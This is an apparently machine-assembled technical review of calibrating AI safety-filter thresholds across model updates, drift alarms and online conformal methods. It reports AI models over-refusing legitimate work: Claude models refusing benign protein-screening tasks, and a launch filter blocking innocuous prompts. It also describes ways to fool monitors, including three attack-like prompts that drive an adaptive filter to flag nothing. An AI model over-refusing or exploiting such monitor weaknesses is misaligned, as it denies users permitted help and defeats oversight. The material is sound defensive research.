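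The last row shows the opposite problem. The false-positive rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier value, but the filter caught half as many attacks, even though AUROC fell by only 0.004. Users would have had fewer reasons to complain, so customer feedback would not have exposed the drop in detection.

Some of the results are borderline. Shire and Kim chose their definition of damage after seeing the first scores, and in four of the ten cases where the rate doubled, the range across random splits included ratios below 2. The largest changes, including those in the first and last rows of the table, are too large for these problems to put them in doubt.

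### Why the two phases differ

Turning a base model into an instruct model may do the most damage, but other differences between the two phases make this uncertain. Eight of the nine first-phase cases involved that change, while most second-phase updates started from a model that already followed instructions. In the first phase, the researchers also gave every model plain text, even instruct models that expect a special conversation format. In the second, they used each instruct model's own format, a different mix of data and five times as many calibration prompts. They also chose the second-phase updates by a rule fixed in advance, which they had not done for the first.

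In three second-phase cases, including the Llama instruct update, the input format changed along with the model. The Llama update doubled the false-positive rate when the probe averaged over the user's message, but more than halved it when the probe read only the last position in the prompt. The researchers also chose the probe's layer again for the last-position test, so the reading position may not be the only cause of the difference. An operator cannot tell from an update's name whether the false-positive rate will rise or fall.

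The four cases in which one released instruct model replaced another are probably the most relevant to a running service. One replacement doubled the false-positive rate, one cut it by more than half, and two left it roughly unchanged. The four later training stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 changed it by factors between 0.78 and 1.06. These cases are too few to estimate how often updates cause damage, but they are enough to show that an operator should check after each update. Shire and Kim did not study a commercial filter, and they assume that the threshold is left in place after an update.

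A looser target reduces the relative change. At a 5% target, six of the 18 thresholds met the definition of damage, compared with 11 at 1%. However, the change can affect more people. When Llama 3.1 went from base to instruct, the rate rose by a factor of 2.15 at the 1% target, or roughly one extra percentage point of legitimate prompts, and by a factor of 1.83 at the 5% target, or roughly four extra points.

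### Evidence for the mechanism

To test whether a shift and a stretch in the scores explain the change in the false-positive rate, Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores of the legitimate prompts to the mean and standard deviation measured after the update, then recalculated the rate. In the second phase, the result matched the real change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. They had recorded this prediction before seeing the scores.

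Many of those combinations barely changed, which makes them easy to match. Among the 22 that did change, the calculation matched 17. It matched only nine when it used the shift alone, so the change in spread matters too. The calculation can explain a change after the fact but cannot forecast one, because it uses scores from the updated model.

Small updates can also push the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold far from its target. The researchers fine-tuned the Mistral base model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After only 25 training steps, the false-positive rate was typically off target by a factor of about 1.6 with the general data and about 10 with the safety data. Longer training did not increase the error.

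The likely reason is the direction in which the activations moved, since only movement along the probe's own direction w changes the score. The safety training moved legitimate prompts slightly towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, whereas the general training moved them almost exactly at right angles to w. This is Shire and Kim's interpretation, and each result comes from a single training run. If it holds more widely, probes most need checking after updates meant to make a model safer.

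### Checking for damage

After an update, an operator can run stored prompts through the new model and compare the new scores with the old ones. Shire and Kim compared several ways of doing this on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase.

The AUROC rule, based on criteria from an earlier benchmark, raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. It requires labelled harmful prompts as well as legitimate ones. The estimated-rate check uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the stored legitimate prompts' scores, before (0) and after (1) the update:

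G = Φ̄((τ − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)

Φ̄(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z, so G estimates the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with a shift of 0.5 and a 20% stretch, G is 6.4. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new distributions of legitimate scores. The researchers also tried counting how many stored legitimate prompts reached the threshold before and after the update.

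| Check | Damage caught | Harmless changes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC rule never raised a false alarm, but it missed almost all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the harmless changes, because it responds to differences anywhere in the score distribution, including far below the threshold.

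The direct count is the simplest check and did about as well as the estimated rate. It makes mistakes because few prompts reach the threshold. At a 1% target, only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts do so before the update. If the true rate doubles, the count reaches 20 only about half the time.

About two-thirds of the 156 combinations were damaged, which is probably a higher share than an operator would see in practice. If one update in ten did damage and the checks stayed as accurate as they were on these combinations, about half of the estimated-rate alarms and about four-fifths of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms would be false. After a false alarm from either check, the operator only has to look at the threshold again.

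Checks on legitimate prompts can also give an imperfect hint about missed attacks. Detection rose in all ten cases where the false-positive rate doubled and fell in the one case where it more than halved, as one would expect if harmful and legitimate scores move together. However, the Qwen update left the false-positive rate almost unchanged, while detection fell by nearly five points.

### Setting the threshold again

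The direct fix is to reset the threshold using the updated model's scores for the stored legitimate prompts. In all nine first-phase cases, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. A single reset is still subject to the usual sampling error, and with 1,000 prompts the resulting false-positive rate ranges from 0.48% to 1.70%.

This repair needs no new labels, but the operator must have kept the prompts as well as their old scores, because the new model has to score them again. It also works only if the prompts represent the legitimate traffic for which the operator chose the target and nobody has tampered with them.

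Resetting the threshold leaves the new detection rate unknown. Across the nine cases, detection after the reset ranged from 35.1% to 72.1%. For the Mistral base-to-instruct update on the first dataset, detection was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% after the reset. On the second dataset, the same three figures were 71.3%, 89.4% and 62.6%. In the other seven cases, the reset left detection close to its original level or above it. An operator needs labelled harmful prompts to find out whether detection has fallen, stayed about the same or risen.

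Resetting the threshold may not be the better choice. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a reset in the first Mistral case would prevent about 141,000 false blocks per million requests but let through about 440 more attacks, or roughly 320 false blocks prevented for each additional missed attack. An operator who considers a missed attack as bad as 1,000 false blocks would do better to keep the old threshold, at least until a better probe is available.

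An operator without stored prompts could instead use live traffic, choosing a new threshold that flags the same share of requests as before. Shire and Kim found that this worked well when the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When it rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and detection fell to between 20% and 32%. Because the share of flagged requests was fixed and harmful prompts took up most of it, the threshold rose and the filter missed more of them.

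The researchers also tried translating the updated model's activations back into the old model's form, without changing the probe or its threshold. AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cases with one version of the method, and in six with the other. Operators therefore have to measure the false-positive rate after this kind of repair too, because the threshold can be wrong even when the ranking is preserved.

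### Replacing the guard model

Sometimes an operator replaces the guard model itself. The old threshold is then even less likely to be right, because two models can use the scale from 0 to 1 quite differently, as the comparison of four guard models at a threshold of 0.5 showed.

A study of a different kind of classifier shows how much the threshold for a given false-alarm rate can vary between models. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) built an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally offers the user a short hint. A small model, the gate, scores each pause and decides whether to speak, so a false alarm is an unwanted interruption rather than a blocked prompt. They compared six gates on the same 28,058 pauses and found the threshold at which each reached a given false-alarm rate.

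| Gate | Threshold for 1% | Threshold for 2% | Threshold for 10% | Hints caught at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.715 | 0.640 | 0.445 | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.360 | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.350 | 69.8% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.370 | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.445 | 0.355 | 0.100 | 65.6% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.060 | 55.0% |

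The thresholds that give a 2% false-alarm rate range from 0.205 to 0.725, a factor of 3.5. Very little of this spread is due to sampling error, since about 490 of the pauses that needed no hint score above each threshold.

Keeping the same threshold after changing the model has a large effect on error rates. A developer who replaced Gemma 3 1B with SmolLM2 and kept the threshold of 0.355 would raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to slightly over 10%. Replacing SmolLM2 with Gemma 3 1B and keeping SmolLM2's threshold of 0.725 would lower the rate to below 1%, but the assistant would miss more of the moments when a hint was useful. In the worst swap that Talukder and Haque report, the smaller Gemma model lost 28 points of F1 at another gate's threshold.

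A better gate does not necessarily need a higher or lower threshold. RoBERTa-large caught the most hints at a 2% false-alarm rate, but its threshold was in the middle of the six. Talukder and Haque therefore recommend setting the threshold again on held-out data whenever the gate changes. The same reasoning applies to safety filters, although the differences between thresholds may be larger or smaller.

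### What providers tell their customers

Many operators rent a guard model from another company. They send text to the provider, get back a score for each category of harm, and compare each score with their own threshold. Operators are therefore responsible for thresholds on scores that the provider can change.

OpenAI warns in its current moderation guide that custom policies based on its category scores "may need recalibration over time", since it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously. The guide's examples request the model by the name "omni-moderation-latest", so a customer who copies them can get a new model without changing any code. OpenAI also advises customers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

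OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) had earlier announced scores that better represented the probability of a violation and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". This may well reduce the changes between versions, but accurate probabilities cannot keep the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold steady when the model improves.

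Suppose half of a set of texts are harmful. An old model scores half the texts 0.9 and the rest 0.1, a new model scores them 0.99 and 0.01, and every score is an accurate probability. At a threshold of 0.5, the old model flags 10% of the harmless texts and the new one flags 1%. The improvement helps everyone in this case, but a customer who wanted to keep the false positive rate at 10% and catch more harmful texts would have to choose a new threshold.

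The French AI company Mistral similarly warns customers in *Moderation & Guardrailing* that policies based on its model's scores "can require recalibration" as the model improves. The default thresholds come from Mistral's internal test set, and customers can set their own for each category. They can also request a specific version of the model, which gives them time to test a new version before switching.

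Customers cannot keep using an old version forever. Mistral's notice retiring an earlier moderation model tells customers to move to the new one and update their configuration, but does not mention checking thresholds. The sample configurations for both models use the same threshold of 0.1 for sexual content and self-harm. A customer who followed the samples could easily assume that the old thresholds still worked.

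The new Mistral model splits a category for dangerous and criminal content into two. A customer with one threshold for the old category now needs two, and a request is blocked if its score in either category exceeds that category's threshold. If each category has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate can be anywhere from 1% to 2%, depending on how often both flag the same harmless text.

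Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave more practical instructions when it updated its image and video moderation service in 2024. In *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, AWS told video customers how to try the new version and asked them to review its labels and confidence scores and adjust their own rules if necessary. AWS would switch accounts automatically on 13 May, but customers could ask to keep the old version until 10 June. The notice included a table matching old categories to new ones, but it did not show how old scores corresponded to new ones.

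Microsoft's practice is less clear from public evidence. In August 2025, a customer asked on the company's support forum about updates to the Azure OpenAI content filter. Bedhiafi (2025) replied in *updates to content filtering* that there was no public changelog and that Microsoft did not always announce updates individually. Bedhiafi is a volunteer moderator, so this is an informed user's account rather than a company statement.

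The OpenAI, Mistral and AWS notices don't include figures for how much an update changes the scores of the same texts. Even with such figures, each customer would need to take their own measurements, because the effect on false blocks depends on how many of their legitimate texts score near the threshold. Customers can rescore a fixed set of legitimate texts after each announced update. Scoring a smaller set every day would also help reveal unannounced updates. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's sensitivity to harmless changes is useful here, since the customer first needs to know whether the model has changed.

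## Does repeated recalibration keep a threshold on target?

An operator who cannot predict when traffic or scores will change may reset the threshold on a schedule. Each reset corrects for recent changes but also introduces a new sampling error, even when nothing has changed.

Suppose an operator collects 1,000 fresh legitimate prompts every month and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, targeting a 1% false-positive rate. By the Beta law, the rate will exceed 1.5% in 6.8% of months, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is 57%. The change from one month to the next has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, or 4,400 false blocks a day on a service with a million daily legitimate prompts.

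An operator who sets the threshold only once runs the 6.8% risk only once, but the error from an unrepresentative sample then lasts all year. Monthly resets average out these sampling errors, so the standard deviation of the whole year's rate falls from 0.31 points to 0.09. If traffic is stable, keeping the old prompts is even better, because a threshold set on twelve months of prompts gives a standard deviation of 0.09 points in each individual month.

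The operator can also test the old threshold on the new prompts before replacing it. If the threshold flags 1% of legitimate prompts overall, it will flag between 4 and 17 in a new sample of 1,000 in all but about one month in forty. An operator who resets the threshold only when the count falls outside that range will make few unnecessary changes, and will have about a 70% chance of detecting a doubled rate in the first month.

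### How far back to look

Pooling old prompts works less well when traffic drifts. Suppose legitimate scores follow the normal model but rise by 0.05 standard deviations a month. The false-positive rate of a fixed threshold would then rise from 1% to 4.2% in a year. The table gives approximate results for an operator who resets the threshold every month using all the prompts from a window of recent months.

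| Window | Calibration prompts | Average false-positive rate | Standard deviation | Typical distance from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 | 1.14% | 0.35 points | 0.38 points |
| 3 months | 3,000 | 1.29% | 0.23 points | 0.37 points |
| 6 months | 6,000 | 1.54% | 0.19 points | 0.57 points |
| 12 months | 12,000 | 2.09% | 0.17 points | 1.10 points |

A short window follows the drift more closely than a long one but adds more noise. The best length depends on which kind of change is coming, which the operator doesn't know when choosing. With this drift, one month and three months do about equally well. With no drift, twelve months would be best. After a sudden jump of half a standard deviation, the one-month window would be back on target as soon as it held only prompts from after the jump, while the twelve-month window would still give a rate of about 1.6% six months later.

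Recalibration can help when the change is large. Rahman and colleagues added growing amounts of simulated noise to the detector that checks AI agents' actions. With a single frozen threshold, the violation rate rose above the 2% limit, while with thresholds recalibrated for each kind of field, it stayed stable. Frozen thresholds for each kind of field also stayed within their limit over nine stages, with violation rates of 0.5% to 1.0%, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% for the recalibrated ones. This suggests that part of the benefit came from having separate thresholds.

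### Evidence from digital-asset enforcement

A study from another field is less encouraging. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, examined thresholds for flagging illicit Bitcoin transactions, using 46,564 labelled examples from 49 consecutive periods. For each period, they trained a classifier on the previous ten periods and chose the threshold that minimised the loss from errors on those ten. They then kept the classifier unchanged and chose the threshold using fewer, more recent periods. The table gives the average loss per period, in units of one false alarm.

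| Periods used to set the threshold | Loss if a miss costs 10 false alarms | Loss if a miss costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 222 | 443 |
| Last 3 | 198 | 372 |
| Last 5 | 197 | 382 |
| Last 7 | 202 | 369 |
| All 10 | 202 | 360 |
| Best threshold in hindsight | 134 | 205 |

No window came close to the best threshold chosen in hindsight, and the shortest window did worst. Bhatt and Sharma call the ten-period threshold static, but they recalculated it for every period. Their result therefore compares longer and shorter windows, and does not test whether recalibration is better than leaving a threshold alone. They also chose the hindsight threshold on the same transactions they scored it on, so some of the gap is due to chance variation that no operator could have predicted.

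The average share of illicit transactions ranged from 2% in the lowest third of periods to 22% in the highest third. The study is therefore more relevant to filters that use the cost rule, whose thresholds depend on prevalence, than to filters with a false-positive target.

Changing the classifier helped more than changing the window. With an ordinary threshold, XGBoost, a more flexible classifier, had an average loss of 114 at the lower cost ratio. This was lower than the first classifier's loss with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. At the higher ratio, XGBoost's loss was 274, which was lower than the first classifier's loss with any feasible threshold but higher than its loss with the hindsight threshold.

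### When the old threshold determines the labels

Bhatt and Sharma had a label for every transaction they used. The operator of a safety filter usually has labels only for flagged prompts, because people review only those. The next calibration set then depends on the previous threshold, which can bias it in either direction.

Suppose an operator always aims to flag 1% of legitimate prompts but recalibrates only on prompts the filter let through. The highest-scoring 1% of legitimate prompts are missing from this set, so a new threshold that flags 1% of the rest flags 1.99% of all legitimate prompts. The next reset raises the rate to 2.97%, and after twelve resets it is about 12%.

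Calibrating on known attacks has the opposite effect. In the normal model, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate catches 57% of attacks, and reviewers see only those. If the operator then sets a new threshold to catch 95% of these known attacks, the filter catches only 54% of all attacks. The operator would believe the miss rate was 5% when it was 46%.

For a false-positive target, the fix is fairly simple. Reviewers identify the legitimate prompts among those flagged, and the operator returns them to the calibration set. Missed attacks remain in the set mislabeled as legitimate, but they have little effect while attacks are rare, because they score below the old threshold.

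Appeals and outside reports can reveal some errors without extra data collection. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that they give minimum error counts, no matter who chooses to complain. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, provided that each reversal corrected a real error. A platform that had promised at most 3% could have met that limit only if more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken or had some other cause, such as new evidence.

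However, a filter can make many errors and still receive few complaints. This matters most for missed attacks, because someone who got help with an attack has no reason to report it.

### What random audits cost

To estimate misses, reviewers have to read prompts the filter passed. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the filter in the normal model misses 431 attacks per million requests. A random sample of 10,000 passed prompts would contain about four of these attacks. Estimating the number of misses to within 25%, at roughly 95% confidence, would take about 147,000 reviews, or 2,450 hours at one minute each.

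Reviewers can find missed attacks more efficiently by concentrating on prompts just below the threshold. If they read 10,000 prompts that score between the levels that 10% and 1% of legitimate prompts exceed, they would find about 35 missed attacks. But about a quarter of the misses score below that band, and the prompt injections that Biswas's detectors missed had average scores close to zero, so some reviews have to cover low scores too. The operator can combine the two samples by weighting each missed attack by the inverse of its chance of review, so that one found in a 1% sample counts as 100.

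In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use this weighting to move a threshold automatically. Reviewers check everything that scores above the threshold and a random share g of the rest. Let α be the largest share of errors allowed to escape review, and η the step size. When a reviewer finds an error above the threshold, the threshold rises by ηα. When a spot check finds an error below it, the threshold falls by η(1 − g − α)/g. With g = 5% and α = 10%, the fall is 170 times as large as the rise.

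Whatever the traffic does, the share of errors that escape review then differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/g) / N

where N is the expected number of errors. With η = 0.01 and g = 1%, N must be 4,000 to guarantee a difference of at most five percentage points. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that means four million requests and about 40,000 spot checks, plus a review of everything above the threshold.

Gibbs and colleagues also give a method that keeps the number of reviews close to the minimum. It learns more slowly because it uses only the errors that reviewers find. Halving its error bound takes about eight times as much traffic, compared with four times for an ordinary estimate.

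They tested their methods on two collections of chatbot responses to harmful requests, with human labels and GPT-5.4 as the automatic judge. On the first, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review was close to the target for all three methods. On the second, it was slightly too high for two of them. Unsafe responses made up 30% and 21% of these collections, a far higher share than most filters would encounter in use. The theory assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. A spot check after the user has received an answer can correct the threshold but cannot undo the harm.

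### Updating after every prompt

Instead of resetting the threshold every month, an operator can adjust it after each prompt. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple way to do this. The method keeps a working target αₜ, which starts at the real target α, and places the threshold at the score that a share αₜ of the calibration scores exceed. Applied to false blocks, the update after each legitimate prompt is

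αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the filter flagged the prompt and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. A false block lowers the working target and so raises the threshold, while each legitimate prompt that passes lowers the threshold slightly.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the traffic. After T legitimate prompts, the average of errₜ differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

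The proof adds up all the updates to the working target. If the working target falls below zero, the filter flags nothing, so the working target can only rise. If it goes above one, the filter flags everything, so it can only fall. It therefore stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1, which limits how far the total number of false blocks can be from αT.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005 to predict stock-market volatility with a 10% error target. The method kept its error rate near that target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. With the same step size and a 1% target, the bound is 199/T, so guaranteeing an average error rate within half a percentage point of the target takes about 40,000 legitimate prompts.

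The average can be right even when the threshold swings widely. At this step size, one false block cuts the working target from 1% to about 0.5%, and three in quick succession push it below zero. The filter then flags nothing, not even attacks, until about 97 more legitimate prompts have passed. An attacker could exploit this by first sending three harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A smaller step would make this harder, but the filter would respond more slowly to real changes.

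Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that such swings never die out if the step size stays constant. They study a version that moves the threshold τ directly:

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + ηₜ(errₜ − α)

If the step ηₜ is constant, the threshold will keep reaching values at which the filter would flag every legitimate prompt and values at which it would flag none, indefinitely, even if the traffic never changes. These extremes may be very rare if the step is small. If the step instead shrinks at a suitable rate, such as t^(−0.6), the threshold settles at the correct value on stable traffic.

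The shrinking step gives a weaker guarantee than a constant one when traffic changes. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound on the error after a million legitimate prompts is 0.8 percentage points with the shrinking step and 0.002 points with a constant step of 0.05. An error of 0.8 points is large for a 1% target. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest making the step larger again when a shift appears, and show that the long-run guarantee still holds if these increases are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast.

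Their experiments also show that monitoring an average error rate can be misleading. The error rate averaged over the last 1,000 examples looked steadier with the constant step than with the shrinking step, but the error rate at each moment was much less steady. The average looked steadier because, after several errors in a row, the constant-step method overcorrected and made another error almost impossible.

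Reviewing the flagged prompts gives these methods nearly all the feedback they need on false blocks. Missed attacks are harder, because nobody learns the true label of a prompt that passes. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume the true label arrives at every step, and that earlier work on partial feedback relied on stable data.

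### Drift alarms

An operator can monitor a filter's scores continuously without labels, and pay for labels only when an alarm signals that the scores have changed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such an alarm on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small classifiers. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The five kinds were paraphrased harmful requests, mixed-language ones, long texts with harmful passages, public jailbreaks, and prompts with optimised suffixes. With 20 random seeds and two window lengths, this made 800 tests.

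The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample of the same size from the start of the stream. Leong counted a success only if the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of the tests. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. All 800 changes eventually set off an alarm, so the failures were all false alarms.

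Depending on the guard model, 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams triggered a false alarm. A service with a million prompts a day handles 2,000 streams of that length, so at these rates it would have roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day.

More varied traffic makes this worse. Leong tested one of the small classifiers on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% when Leong recalibrated the alarm on representative traffic. The alarm's threshold, like the filter's, therefore becomes unreliable when traffic changes.

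The constructed shifts are much easier to detect than most real ones, because almost all the traffic changed from harmless to harmful at once, whereas real attacks are usually a small part of the stream. In a simulation with partial changes, the monitor detected the new prompts in at least 80% of runs only once they made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to detect the change. Its false-alarm rate on varied traffic was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

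Some test prompts did not contain the intended change because the software cut the long texts to 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless text in two-thirds of them. The tests also did not measure whether the guard models had become less accurate. Attacks that score like ordinary prompts would not set off the alarm.

### Adjusting without new labels

After an alarm, an operator might try to adjust the threshold using the old labelled examples. Weighted conformal prediction gives each old example x the weight

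w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so that examples typical of the new traffic count for more. Gibbs and Candès point out that this requires an accurate ratio and a stable relationship between inputs and labels.

Leong estimated the ratio by training a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a guard model uses to represent text. For three of the four guard models, the classifier separated the two groups perfectly and gave every old example the minimum weight. Because the weights were all equal, they made almost no adjustment, but the software reported no error. The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, was at its maximum of 300, which an operator could easily mistake for a good sign.

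For Llama Guard 3 on the jailbreak shift, the method's prediction set contained the true label for only about 55% of examples, against a target of 90%. That share rose to 89% when Leong compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights. However, all the calibration examples were harmless and all the examples after the shift were harmful, which violated the method's assumptions even before the weights failed. These figures are therefore a poor guide to recovery from ordinary drift.

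### When to recalibrate, retrain or stop relying on the filter

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a full cycle of alarm, audit and repair on Llama Guard 3. They added small probes that estimate whether each verdict is wrong and reverse it if an error is likely. After an alarm, they labelled 300 new examples at a time and retrained the probes. They accepted a repair if detection had fallen by no more than five points and false positives had risen by no more than five.

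The researchers introduced ten kinds of harmful content that the probes had not seen, with ten runs for each. Retraining the probes passed in 79 of the 100 runs, with a median of 600 labels. Another eight runs passed with more labels, but 13 failed even after using every available example. Many of the successes needed little repair, since detection improved in only 44 of the 79 and the median gain was 1.4 points. Retraining probes is a more flexible repair than moving a threshold, so a threshold reset alone would probably fail more often.

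In one of the 13 failed cases, Sandoval and Topcu retrained Llama Guard itself. The retrained model caught more harmful content, but in four of five runs it also blocked too much harmless content. After they refitted the probes to the retrained model, it met both limits in all five runs.

They also ran sequences of attacks, adding each repaired attack to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. Two of the five sequences ended with a new attack that set off no alarm. Nobody collected labels in those cases, so the damage remained unknown. Operators who recalibrate alarms on recent traffic should therefore remove known attacks first and run some random audits even when no alarm sounds.

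Recalibration is the right fix when error rates have shifted but the guard model still separates attacks from legitimate prompts well enough. To check this, an operator can take recent labelled prompts of both kinds and look for a threshold that meets the limits on both false blocks and misses. If one exists, the operator can adopt it and confirm it on fresh prompts. If no threshold meets both limits on a reasonably large sample, the guard model needs retraining and then a new threshold.

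An operator who checks only false positives may never discover a drop in detection. Suppose new attacks reduce the distance between the two groups in the normal model from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.5. Monthly recalibration would keep the false-positive rate near 1%, but detection would fall from 57% to 20%.

Retraining is not enough if attackers find new methods faster than the operator can collect labels and repair the filter, or if audits are too small to measure the miss rate. In either case, the operator should stop relying on the score to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones on subjects where one miss could do severe harm. Until a better guard model passes its tests, the operator can block the whole subject, send every request about it to human reviewers or limit access to vetted users. For less dangerous subjects, the filter may still be worth keeping as one safeguard among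 several, because even 20% detection stops some attacks.

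## What should be reported about a threshold's uncertainty?

People outside a company can judge its threshold only from what the company publishes. For the best-documented filters, this includes a target rate and the rule used to set the threshold, but seldom how far the realised rates might be from the target.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic's first paper on its filters, *Constitutional Classifiers*, states its selection rule in full. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. These were 0.5 percentage points of added false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a 5% false-positive rate on single WildChat prompts, and 5 points of added false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the filter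 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 points, or 19 conversations. By the paper's method, the 95% interval for this increase is roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. The interval treats the thresholds as fixed, so it covers only measurement error.

A false-positive rate and a miss rate are useful together only if they come from the same filter at the same threshold. The paper's best-known result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of paid attempts, comes from an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The filter with the 0.38-point increase covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automated attacks. The paper explains this, but a reader who remembers only the two headline results will attribute both to the same filter.

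In the follow-up paper, Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, a drop of about seven-eighths. They also report 0.073% for their own rebuilt version of the older design, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. They give no interval for the 0.05% or the 0.073%, but the 0.05% comes from a month of production traffic, so its sampling error is probably negligible.

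Sampling error matters more for the attack results. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If both systems were equally robust and the attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind are unusually open about how they chose their threshold. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. They published results for both weights, including these for their selected probe design:

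| | Weight of 1 | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The intervals that Kramár and colleagues report are harder to use. Their main results table has none, and their main chart has two kinds. The probes' intervals show how much results vary when the researchers train 100 copies from random starting points and pick the best, while the language models' intervals show the error from a finite test set. The paper explains this difference, but neither kind includes how much results would change if the threshold were chosen on different validation data. Some test groups were also small. The false-positive rates for long security conversations move in steps of 1.64 points, which implies only 61 conversations.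 The selected probe flagged seven of them, so its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

Launch announcements give less detail. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* pointed out that Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions flagged, is not a false-positive rate, which could be higher or lower. If the filter flags harmful sessions more often than legitimate ones, it must flag a smaller share of legitimate sessions than of all sessions. However, the share of individual requests or of biologists' sessions that it flags could be higher.

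Anthropic said that the later Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Customers cannot tell from this how many requests the filter is likely to block. The update notices from OpenAI, Mistral and AWS omit similar information.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* comes closer to a full account. It gives the source and size of the calibration set, repeats the calibration on a second source, and reports intervals for its main comparison. It also reports that one guard with a 1% target flagged 1.4% of 2,000 fresh harmless prompts. Chance alone could produce a rate from about 0.5% to 1.5%, so this result does not indicate a fault.

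### What counts as a flag or a miss

The same paper shows why a single miss rate can mislead. A miss causes no harm if the language model then refuses the request, so the paper separates requests that the model answered at least once in eight attempts from those it always refused. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of harmful requests worded directly, but only 35% of the 71 that the model answered. Publishing only the first figure would make the filter look much more useful than it was.

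Results also depend on what counts as a flag. Ali and colleagues asked Claude models to screen protein sequences and found that some models often refused to do the task. Claude Opus 4.8 refused for 76% of toxins and 7% of benign sequences. Counting these refusals as hazard warnings, rather than leaving them out, changed the true-positive rate about tenfold. A refusal stops the request but does not show that the model recognised a toxin, so a report should give results with and without refusals counted as flags.

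### A false-positive rate that was wrong by a factor of 30

DonkeyRail is a public filter for AI email assistants. Some attacks spread by making an assistant copy malicious instructions into its replies, so the filter flags replies that closely resemble messages the assistant has read. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, checked the published error rates of 21 versions of the filter. One version had a published false-positive rate of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5. When Xiao applied that threshold, that version flagged 23 of 1,500 legitimate replies, or 1.5%.

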